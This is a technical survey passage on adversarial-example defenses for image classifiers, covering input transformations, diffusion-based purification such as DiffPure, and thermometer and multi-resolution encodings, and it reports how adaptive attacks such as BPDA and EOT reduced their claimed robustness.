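- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, taken from a database of a million patches cut from clean photographs. For each patch of the input, it finds the ten most similar patches in the database and picks one at random.

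Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels, so it is low for smooth pictures. If x is the input and m is a mask with 1 for every kept pixel and 0 for every dropped one, the method looks for the picture z that minimizes

‖m · (z − x)‖₂ + λ TV(z).

The first term keeps z close to the remaining pixels, and the second removes fine variation, including much of an ordinary perturbation. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.03.

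Bit-depth reduction shows why erasing small changes doesn't guarantee robustness. The eight levels are about 36 steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who can change each value by up to eight steps cannot affect a value of 100, because every value from 92 to 108 rounds to 109. But 90 rounds to 73 and 98 rounds to 109, so a change of eight steps becomes a change of 36. The attacker can raise a rounded value only if the original is within eight steps below a rounding threshold, which is true of about 22% of evenly spread values. Each of these rises by 36 steps, so the average rise over all the values is still about eight. For a linear classifier whose weights are unrelated to the pixel values, rounding therefore leaves the total shift an attacker can cause in the output, ε‖w‖₁, almost unchanged.

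The transformations also reduced clean accuracy. Quilting reduced it severely when the classifier was trained only on untransformed images, so Guo and colleagues retrained the network on transformed ones. Clean accuracy was then 69.66% with quilting, 66.29% with total variation minimization and 65.41% with cropping, six to eleven points below the undefended network.

Guo and colleagues measured attack size as the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the L2 norm of the image, and set this ratio to 0.06 in their main comparison. Their attacker knew the retrained network and its weights but not the transformation, a setting they call gray-box. Across four attacks, the lowest accuracy was 41.06% with cropping, 31.37% with total variation minimization and 30.51% with quilting. They judged bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression to be weak defenses against this attacker. They expected the other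 methods to be stronger because an attacker cannot easily differentiate through them or predict their random choices.

Athalye and colleagues dealt with both obstacles by using EOT, BPDA or both, depending on the defense. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% even for the strongest of the five defenses, although it had to produce one particular wrong label for each image. The L2 ratio was 0.01, a sixth of the size at which the defenses had appeared to keep 30% to 40% accuracy.

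These are L2 results, so they do not give a robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 or 8/255. The perturbations were tiny, though. Guo and colleagues give an example in which an L-infinity attack of 0.03 corresponds to an L2 ratio of 0.075. By that proportion, a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to an L-infinity change of about 1/255. The audit paper gives the equivalent root-mean-square change as 0.05 in one place and 0.005 in another, and only 0.005 fits this calculation.

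### Random resizing and padding

Cihang Xie and colleagues defended a classifier using only random resizing and padding. Their method enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position in a black 331 by 331 frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The classifier was InceptionV3, which has 78.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet without the defense.

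They ran separate attacks on the bare classifier, a single fixed combination, and a small set of fixed combinations. The last was the strongest and left 32.8% accuracy on the images that the network had originally labeled correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible.

Athalye and colleagues found that the strongest of these attacks had fitted its perturbation to the few combinations it used. When they used EOT instead, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the network mislabeled the picture in all ten random draws. A network that labels a picture correctly at every size and position probably responds to similar patterns in each version, which would explain why a single perturbation can work for nearly all of them.

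This budget is twice the 4/255 usually used on ImageNet, and the audit gives no result for the smaller budget. Still, an attack that succeeds ten times out of ten is strong evidence that the random choices added little protection.

### Purification before diffusion models

Purification replaces fixed image processing with a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like. PixelDefend, from 2018, used a PixelCNN, which assigns a probability to any picture by predicting each color value from the ones before it. PixelDefend tries to find the most probable picture near the input, on the theory that adversarial examples are improbable. It goes through the values one by one and chooses a likely setting for each, without moving any value by more than a set amount.

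PixelDefend reported 46% robust accuracy for an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity bound of 0.031. The paper did not test an attack on the whole system, because gradients vanish over its long chain of predictions. Athalye and colleagues attacked the whole system using BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%. The classifier had 95% accuracy on clean images. Placing PixelDefend before an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than that network had alone.

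The audit also found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce, which even a perfect purifier would return unchanged. Restricting inputs to images a generative model can produce is therefore not enough to exclude adversarial examples. Defense-GAN's search for the closest image is imperfect, and 55% accuracy remained on MNIST under an L2 attack.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
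|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling, ImageNet | 65.41% | 41.06% (L2 ratio 0.06) | 0% (L2 ratio 0.01) |
| Total variation minimization, ImageNet | 66.29% | 31.37% (L2 ratio 0.06) | 0% (L2 ratio 0.01) |
| Image quilting, ImageNet | 69.66% | 30.51% (L2 ratio 0.06) | 0% (L2 ratio 0.01) |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 78.0% without the defense | 32.8% (L-infinity 0.031) | 0% (L-infinity 0.031) |
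| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 46% (L-infinity 0.031) | 9% (L-infinity 0.031) |

### How DiffPure works

Diffusion models generate better pictures than earlier generators, and they learn by removing random noise, which makes them a natural choice for purification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which handles every input in three steps:

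1. Shrink the values of the image x slightly and add noise, x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · z. Here z is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The setting t* lies between 0 and 1, and as it rises α falls from 1 toward 0, so less of the image and more of the noise remains.
2. Run a pretrained diffusion model backward from t* to 0. At each small step, the model estimates how to make the picture less noisy, moves it slightly that way and adds a little fresh noise. With the standard CIFAR-10 setting, t* = 0.1, this takes 100 steps.
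3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

At t* = 0.1, α is about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast. The noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0–255 scale, roughly five times the L-infinity budget of 8, so it seems large enough to mask the perturbation.

That comparison is misleading, because random noise mostly cancels over many pixels, as it did for the linear classifier. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 norm of 1.65 after the shrinking in step 1. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.16 along the perturbation's direction, about a tenth of that norm. Adding noise therefore doesn't erase such a perturbation, and the denoising has to remove most of it.

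Nie and colleagues prove two results that pull t* in opposite directions. As t* rises, the distribution of attacked images moves closer to the distribution of clean ones, so more noise should help. But the guarantee on how close the purified picture x̂ stays to the clean picture x gets worse:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

Here δ is the perturbation, and γ grows from zero as t* increases. C₁ depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and C₂ depends on how large the model's corrections can be. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the middle term alone is about eight times the size of the largest permitted perturbation, so the bound does not guarantee that the purified image is close to the original.

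With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure reached 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, measured on 512 images. The best WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained without extra data reached 87.50% and 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 reached 67.79% and 40.93%, compared with 64.02% and 37.89% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50.

DiffPure also seemed to protect against several kinds of attack at once. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on L-infinity perturbations kept 49.0% accuracy under an L-infinity attack, but only 19.2% under an L2 attack and 4.8% under an attack that shifts pixel positions. DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under the same three attacks.

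### The noise level and clean accuracy

Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image. When Nie and colleagues raised t* from 0.075 to 0.1, clean accuracy fell from 91.03% to 89.02% and accuracy under BPDA with EOT rose from 77.43% to 81.40%. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim used a stronger attack and tested a wider range, from 30 to 300 noise steps out of 1,000. Clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell because the classifier could no longer recognize the denoised images. Purifying the same image several times also raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

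Guided purification, or GDMP, tries to avoid this loss by steering the denoising so that the result stays similar to the input. Lee and Kim tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with PGD and EOT:

| Guidance toward the input | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 38.44% |
| By squared pixel difference | 89.96% | 24.06% |
| By structural similarity, a measure closer to human perception | 93.75% | 6.88% |

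Guidance recovered six points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by more than thirty. The input that it preserves includes the perturbation, so the closer a purifier stays to its input, the less of the perturbation it removes. This trade-off resembles the one in adversarial training, even though the classifier's weights never change.

Clean accuracy also falls more on harder datasets. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested DiffPure with a smaller diffusion model. Clean accuracy fell from 95.12% to 85.94% on CIFAR-10, from 76.66% to 57.52% on CIFAR-100, and from 71.37% to 57.13% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 20.41%. With 100 similar classes, small errors in the rebuilt image are more likely to change the predicted class.

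### Lower scores from better gradients

Computing an exact gradient through DiffPure requires storing the intermediate results of 100 passes through a large diffusion network, which takes more memory than most GPUs have. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which needs little memory because it recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. In practice, the accuracy of this gradient depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

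Lee and Kim attacked diffusion purification using a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, so the attacker can differentiate through all of them directly. Against DiffPure, PGD with EOT left 74.38% accuracy with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate. AutoAttack with the same surrogate left 63.60%, and BPDA left 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes BPDA's weakness here to its use of the identity function in place of the purifier, which is a poor approximation because diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images.

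Two groups reached similar figures with exact gradients, saving memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% for DiffPure. Liu and colleagues measured 55.96% with 20 PGD steps and 10 noise draws per step, and 48.93% with 200 steps and 20 draws. The larger attack took about seven days on eight GPUs for 1,024 ImageNet images, so few groups are likely to repeat it, and many published scores for purifiers come from weaker attacks.

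In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors even in these gradient computations, such as rounding in some earlier code that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. They also used up to 128 noise draws per step, where others had used 10 or 20. With corrected gradients and a single purification of the final image, DiffPure kept 48.05% accuracy, close to the earlier estimates.

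Kassis and colleagues' larger objection is to testing a random defense with one draw. If an attacked picture gets the right label 90% of the time after purification, it will probably pass a single test, but if the attacker can submit it ten times, the chance that all ten labels are right is only 35%. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had made the same point about resubmission in *DiffHammer*. When Kassis and colleagues counted a picture as correctly classified only if all ten purified copies got the right label, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 17.19%. With a majority vote over the ten copies, it was 39.45%.

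| Evaluation of DiffPure, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with EOT and surrogate gradients | 90.07% | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, PGD with EOT and exact gradients | 90.49% | 45.83% |
| Liu and colleagues, PGD with EOT, 200 steps | 89.26% | 48.93% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten copies | 91.02% | 39.45% |
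| Kassis and colleagues, all ten copies correct | 89.06% | 17.19% |

The last two rows use a larger classifier, a WideResNet-70-16, and were tested on only 256 images, so each has a standard error of two to three points. Both accuracies are well below 70.64%. The 17.19% applies when an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success, as with a spam filter. The 39.45% is the better estimate for a defender who can run ten purifications per image.

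### How much of the robustness is randomness

When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the denoising steps, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness makes the defense stronger.

Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker the exact noise values the purifier would use. Both purifiers they tested then lost most of their robustness. One adds noise only in the first step, and knowing that noise was enough to defeat it. The other also adds noise during denoising, and it kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew both sets of values. An attacker who averages gradients over many noise draws finds a direction that works moderately well for all of them, but a much better direction usually exists for any particular draw.

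Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked pictures further from the clean ones, contrary to the usual explanation that it moves them closer. With DiffPure-style sampling on CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the clean picture rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it, and the largest change to any pixel value grew from 0.031 to 0.316. Structural similarity to the clean picture, a measure closer to human perception, also fell.

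Most of this movement comes from the random draws, which affected the output about 170 times as much as the choice of perturbation. When the researchers held the draws fixed, the purifier shrank the radius of a cluster of perturbed images from 1.00 to 0.24. Yuezhang and Wei attribute the robustness that remains with fixed draws to this compression, and the rest of the robustness to the attacker's inability to find the best direction.

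They cite an accuracy of 16.8% when the attacker knows the random draws. Compared with Lee and Kim's 46.84%, this suggests that about 30 points, nearly two thirds of DiffPure's robust accuracy, depend on randomness. The split is approximate because the two figures come from different experiments.

Whether those 30 points count depends on the threat model. An attacker who knows the defense and the weights still cannot normally predict a fresh random draw, and Athalye and colleagues also let defenders keep such draws secret. The randomness therefore gives real protection against a single attempt, but that protection weakens with each further attempt, and the classifier remains as fragile as before on any draw that suits the attacker.

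Liu and colleagues tried to strengthen the diffusion model by training it further on images with adversarial perturbations, which they first reshaped to resemble ordinary noise. This raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% under their larger attack, with almost no change in clean accuracy. It also helped when the attacker knew the random draws. The method brings purification closer to adversarial training, although it doesn't change the classifier.

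### Purification against adversarial training

Lee and Kim also designed a better purifier. It purifies each image eight times, adding little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and averages ten runs. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, it reached 90.16% clean accuracy and 55.82% under PGD with EOT. A network with the same architecture, adversarially trained using generated images, reached 87.51% clean accuracy and 66.01% under PGD. The purifier's clean accuracy was thus under three points higher, but its robust accuracy was about ten points lower.

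Combining adversarial training with purification lowered robust accuracy. A larger adversarially trained network had 69.03% robust accuracy on its own, 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 noise steps, and 52.97% behind one with 200. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination improved robustness, but their evaluation relied on the weaker adjoint gradients.

ImageNet has been the best case for purification. Lee and Kim's purifier reached 70.74% clean and 42.15% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 63.86% and 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison. To limit computation, however, they ran the attack for only 20 steps. When Liu and colleagues raised the steps from 20 to 200 and doubled the number of noise draws, the robust accuracy of their own ImageNet purifier fell from 46.92% to 35.31%. Kassis and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 12.11% to 21.09%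 for DiffPure on ImageNet when all eight purified copies had to be classified correctly, and 29.69% to 32.81% under a majority vote. *Keep It Real* reports an attack at 8/255 on a diffusion purifier whose published robust accuracy was 42.15% at 4/255. Of 64 images that the system had classified correctly before the attack, 14.1% were still classified correctly in the worst case after 100 steps.

Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *NADD*, add more noise in both directions and correct the result to keep it close to the input. They report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, which they call a record. The figure is probably too high because they measured it with AutoAttack, which left 17 points more accuracy than PGD with EOT in Lee and Kim's tests of DiffPure. Such errors can be large. MimicDiffusion generates the purified image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its developers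 reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their attack missed the gradient through the guidance. When Kassis and colleagues included it, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 copies and to 2.73% when every copy had to be classified correctly.

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighboring pixels, so that random noise cannot easily mask them. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 2.73% and 3.13%, even under a majority vote. An adversarially trained network did no better, at 0.78%. The attack limits a measure of visible difference instead of the largest change to any pixel value, so the result does not measure accuracy at 8/255, but it is evidence against the idea that purifiers protect against every kind of small change. *TARO* (2026) describes a purifier that is substantially more robust to this attack, in a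 test where two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0.0%. That result comes from the defense's developers, and DiffPure's history is a reason to wait for an attack designed by someone else before relying on it.

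## Changing how pixel values are encoded

Every front end in the previous section returns an image, so the classifier still receives one number for each color value. An encoding changes that format. It can limit each value to a few levels or replace it with a row of numbers, and the classifier usually trains on the new format from the start. Encodings need almost no computation. In 2018, one of them, thermometer encoding, appeared to nearly double the robust accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

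### Rounding, one-hot codes and thermometer codes

Quantization divides the scale from 0 to 1 into buckets and rounds each pixel value to the middle of its bucket. With ten equal buckets, 0.66 falls in the bucket from 0.6 to 0.7 and becomes 0.65. The result is still a number on the same scale, and the network's first layer still multiplies it by a single weight.

A one-hot code has one bit per bucket and switches on only the bit for the bucket containing the value. With ten equal buckets between 0 and 1, 0.66 becomes 0000001000. A thermometer code has one bit per threshold and switches on every bit whose threshold the value exceeds. With thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, 0.66 exceeds six of them and becomes 1111110000. The tenth bit never switches on, since no value exceeds 1. Papers write the bits in different orders, which makes no difference to a network that learns a separate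 weight for each bit. Either code with ten levels turns a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers into 30,720 bits.

All three codes discard the position of a value within its bucket, but the two vector codes let the first layer respond nonlinearly to the bucket itself. After rounding, a step from 0.15 to 0.25 and a step from 0.65 to 0.75 both change a first-layer unit's input by 0.1 times its weight. A thermometer code gives each step its own weight. If the fifth weight is 1 and all the others are 0, the unit receives 1 from every value above 0.5 and 0 from every other value, so a pixel at 0.66 has to fall by 0.16 before the unit's input changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on the nearly linear behavior of networks, and Athalye and colleagues explain that thermometer encoding was meant to break that linearity.

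One-hot codes lose the order of the levels. The codes for 0.65 and 0.75 differ in two bits, and so do the codes for 0.05 and 0.95. Thermometer codes keep the order, so the first pair differs in one bit and the second in nine.

### Bucket edges

An attacker with a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, can move a value of 0.66 anywhere between 0.629 and 0.691. This whole range lies inside one bucket, so the perturbation changes none of the three codes. A value of 0.69 is close to an edge.

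| Pixel value | Rounded number | One-hot code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.65 | 0000001000 | 1111110000 |
| 0.66 raised by 8/255, to 0.691 | 0.65 | 0000001000 | 1111110000 |
| 0.69 | 0.65 | 0000001000 | 1111110000 |
| 0.69 raised by 8/255, to 0.721 | 0.75 | 0000000100 | 1111111000 |

In the last row, rounding enlarges the attacker's change, as it did with bit-depth reduction.

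Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, count how much of a thermometer code is exposed in this way. If x_j are the input values and τ_k the thresholds, the exposure is

H = the number of pairs (j, k) with |x_j − τ_k| ≤ ε.

An attacker can flip a bit only if its threshold lies within ε of the pixel value. If H is the number of such bits, at most H bits can change, and when H is zero the attacker cannot affect the classifier. In their example, the values 0.34 and 0.74 are each compared with thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and ε is 0.07. The attacker can raise the first value to 0.4 and the second to 0.8 but can reach no other thresholds, so H is 2.

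With ten buckets and a budget of 8/255, the exposed zones around the nine inner edges cover 56% of the scale. If the values of a CIFAR-10 image were spread evenly, the attacker could change the codes of about 1,700 of its 3,072 values.

Moving the edges between codes does not help. If an encoding gave the same code to any two pixel levels up to eight steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255, then 0 and 8 would share a code, as would 8 and 16, and so on up to 255, so every level would have the same code. Any encoding that keeps some information therefore has an edge somewhere, and a small perturbation can change the code of values near it.

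An encoding can still remove every permitted change if clean images have no pixel values near the boundaries between codes. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) states that if the clean input already lies on the grid, rounding back to the grid removes any L-infinity change smaller than half a step. For inputs that are all 0 or 1, half a step is 0.5, and the paper's rounded models kept exactly their clean accuracy under one-step attacks up to a budget of 0.3. At 8/255, the grid would need steps of at least 17 on the scale from 0 to 255, which leaves at most 16 levels, while photographs use all 256. Using experiments and theory, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* that discretization is unlikely to work on any but the simplest datasets. It did well on MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits, but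 strong white-box attacks broke it on harder datasets.

Adding thresholds increases the exposure to attack. Coutinho and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST with a weightless network, a classifier that stores bit patterns in lookup tables instead of learning numerical weights. They ran a random search that pushes single pixels just across a threshold, with an L2 budget of 3. They also trained an ordinary network to imitate the weightless one, computed PGD examples on it with an L-infinity budget of 0.15, and counted how many of the examples that fooled the imitation also fooled the original.

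| Thresholds per pixel | Pixels whose code can change at 0.15 | Success of the random search | Success of transferred PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 60.2% | 4.18% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 74.9% | 8.22% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 89.6% | 17.12% |
| 6 | 100% | 94.8% | 30.80% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.0% throughout. The attack success rate jumps to 100% in the last row because 81% of MNIST test pixels are exactly 0, and the lowest of six evenly spaced thresholds is 0.143, just within the attacker's reach. Neither attack is a white-box gradient attack, so the success rates are lower limits.

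The position of the thresholds matters as much as their number. One weightless design places them where the training values cluster, which helps to tell similar values apart. For a pixel with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, all four thresholds lie between 0.757 and 0.843, so raising the value from 0.75 to 0.85 changes the code from 0000 to 1111. Random noise of size 0.1 lowered this model's accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%. With evenly spaced thresholds, the same model had 94.16% clean accuracy and 94.33% under the noise.

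### Thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) presented *Thermometer Encoding* at ICLR. They combined their codes with adversarial training, which required a new attack because PGD cannot take small steps between binary codes. The attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), works on the codes directly. For each pixel, it represents the choice among the levels within the budget as a soft mixture, adjusts the mixture using gradients, and selects one level at the end. They generated the training images with seven steps of LS-PGA.

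| Input to the adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel values | 87.67% | 41.78% |
| One-hot code | 88.67% | 67.83% |
| Thermometer code | 89.88% | 79.16% |

These results would have been remarkable because clean and robust accuracy rose together. The thermometer network's 79.16% still exceeds the 75.28% of the best model in Bunzel's 2026 survey. But LS-PGA works only on encoded inputs, so the plain and encoded networks cannot have been tested with the same attack. The comparison is fair only if LS-PGA is about as strong on codes as PGD is on pixels.

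The original evaluation already contained a warning sign of gradient masking. Adversarial examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, well below its accuracy under the white-box attack.

### The thermometer re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA, replacing each on/off bit on the backward pass with a ramp that starts at the bit's threshold and rises with the pixel value. For a pixel value of 0.66, the ten ramps give 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. The pixel's gradient is the sum of the gradients for the six bits that are on, which gives PGD a direction for changing the original value.

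On a network with thermometer encoding and no adversarial training, LS-PGA reduced accuracy to 50% at a budget of 0.031. The BPDA attack reduced it to 1% at half that budget and to 0% at 0.031, no better than an undefended network. For the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the published accuracy of about 80% under LS-PGA, then lowered it to 30% with their own attack. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy in the same audit, so adding the encoding made the network less robust.

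The attack used for training explains this result. An adversarially trained network learns to resist the perturbations that its training attack finds, so the attack needs to come close to the worst permitted change. LS-PGA was too weak for this. On the network without adversarial training, it left half of the test images correctly classified, although an adversarial example existed for every one of them. A network trained on LS-PGA images can lower its loss by resisting the changes LS-PGA tends to produce, and the training never penalizes its errors elsewhere in the ball. Catastrophic overfitting to one-step attacks is a similar failure. The plain network had trained against PGD with usable gradients, so its robustness carried over to other attacks.

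A weak training attack may also explain the higher clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy rises as the training budget shrinks, and an attack that wastes much of its budget acts like one with a smaller budget. The thermometer network's 2.2-point gain in clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the encoding. Athalye and colleagues report no thermometer network trained against their stronger attack, so their 30% applies only to the published combination of encoding and training. How the encoding would perform with better training remains unknown.

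An attacker can fool the network without knowing about the encoding. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) attacked the audit's adversarially trained thermometer network using only its logits. They recorded its logits on noisy copies of the test images, trained ordinary networks to reproduce them, and computed adversarial examples on these substitutes. With one substitute, they fooled the thermometer network on 96 to 99 of 100 test images, and with four, they fooled it on all 100. However, the smallest average L2 norm of their perturbations was 2.79, while a perturbation within the L-infinity budget of 8/255 can have an L2 norm of at most 1.74. Many of their examples must therefore have exceeded the budget, so the experiment does not give a robust accuracy at 8/255.

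### Multi-resolution input

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, give the network more versions of each picture instead of fewer levels. They shrink a CIFAR-10 image from 32 by 32 pixels to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4, scale the copies back up, and stack all four versions, so the network receives 12 values per pixel position instead of three. Each copy also gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and color. They compare this to the human eye, which constantly moves and sees an object at different degrees of blur.

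Shrinking an image blends neighboring pixels, so a fine pattern of increases and decreases in pixel values mostly cancels in the 4-by-4 copy. An attacker can still change that copy by raising or lowering pixel values together across a whole area, but this is a much more restricted perturbation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that images altered to fool their network often looked to people like the new class.

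With the multi-resolution input alone and no adversarial training, a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet reached 89.17% clean and 41.44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the version of AutoAttack for randomized models on 128 images. The same table lists lower robust accuracies, 32.81% and 21.88%, for the two attacks in that suite. The full defense adds a classifier at many layers and combines their scores with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score, then each class's highest score across the layers, and takes a middle or third-highest value for each class, so that no single layer can decide the result. Three such networks together reached 90.20% clean and 71.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 67.71% and 48.16% on CIFAR-100.

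In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its official code and found two signs of masking. First, the loss had sharp spikes around each image, most of which came from the random changes to the input. Second, when they retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, the original attack found one for only 60% of the images.

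They then built a stronger attack in stages, each tested on 100 images at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more random draws and the margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
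| Best of this attack and a variant of Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax, which had been masking gradients, while computing the perturbation. The final test still included CrossMax. The audit gives no separate figure for the multi-resolution input, but a complete defense that includes it kept about 11% robust accuracy, so the input is unlikely to provide the 41% first reported for it.

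The first version of this evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero because the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found perturbations of 83/255 in examples from the code and calculated that they could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the table above shows the corrected results. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

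Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under properly bounded attacks, using a larger model with all 54 layers. This is higher than 13.6% but less than half of the original claim. Fort also showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled the model and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. The audience agreed with the model's wrong answers. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some successful attacks at 8/255 do change what a picture shows, but two images are too few to estimate how often that happens here.

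### Dithering and learned codes

Several groups proposed new discrete codes in 2026, mostly for large networks that are too expensive to retrain. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) applied dithering to the input images of DINOv2, a vision network trained once on a large image collection and reused for many tasks. Dithering rounds each color value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighboring pixels, so the average color of an area stays about right. The researchers tested it on Pascal VOC photographs at a budget of 3/255 with the SIA attack, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation still works after preprocessing. A version of the attack designed with knowledge of the defense also rounded the image at some steps and replaced the rounding with the identity function in the backward pass.

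| Front end | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under SIA | Accuracy under informed SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.39% | |
| Plain rounding, 3 levels | 85.85% | 65.66% | |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.74% | 75.23% | 69.33% |
| Dithering, 4 levels | 93.32% | 55.44% | 45.87% |
| Dithering, 5 levels | 94.23% | 33.29% | 25.95% |
| Dithering, 10 levels | 94.76% | 2.10% | |
| Blur alone | 90.83% | 69.72% | 67.37% |
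| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.83% | 79.55% | 77.33% |

Each increase in the number of levels, from three to ten, raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness. Blur alone accounts for most of the robustness in the last row.

The accuracies reported under the informed attack are probably too high. The attack became much weaker when it rounded the image at every step, leaving 91.61% accuracy even on the undefended network, compared with 0.39% without rounding. Belousov and colleagues attribute this to overly constrained gradients, but it also means that the approximate gradients worked badly when the attack followed the defense most closely. The attack they describe also simulates the rounding but not the blur, which is smooth, so an attacker can differentiate it.

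*QCLR* (2026) applies rounding to a network that recognizes human actions from skeleton movement. As the rounding step shrinks, clean accuracy again rises toward that of the original network and robustness falls. The paper describes the method as breaking the flow of gradients, which is a reason to wait for tests with BPDA before trusting the robustness results.

Learned codes also have edges, where a small change to the input can change the code. A discrete image tokenizer converts a picture into vectors and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so the code changes only when a different entry becomes the nearest. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) compares four objectives for attacking such a code. In nearly all cases, the most effective one ignores the listed entries and pushes the vector, before it is replaced, away from its clean value.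 An attacker can thus move toward an edge even on steps that do not yet change the code.

### Clean accuracy and discarded information

Merging pixel levels lowers clean accuracy only when the classifier relies on the difference between them. On MNIST, using a single threshold per pixel lowered accuracy by at most half a point. On Pascal VOC, rounding to three levels lowered it by nine points, and rounding to two lowered it by 33.

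Missing information explains only part of such a loss. Dithering to two levels left DINOv2 with 27.52% clean accuracy, and blurring the dithered images raised it to 89.25%. Blurring cannot restore detail lost to rounding, so most of the loss came from dot patterns unlike anything in the network's training. Training a classifier on the encoded images should avoid this part of the loss, but not the part caused by merging levels. Random noise also removes information. The multi-resolution input keeps a full-size copy of the image but adds noise to it, and clean accuracy is about 89%, some six points below that of a typical undefended CIFAR-10 network.

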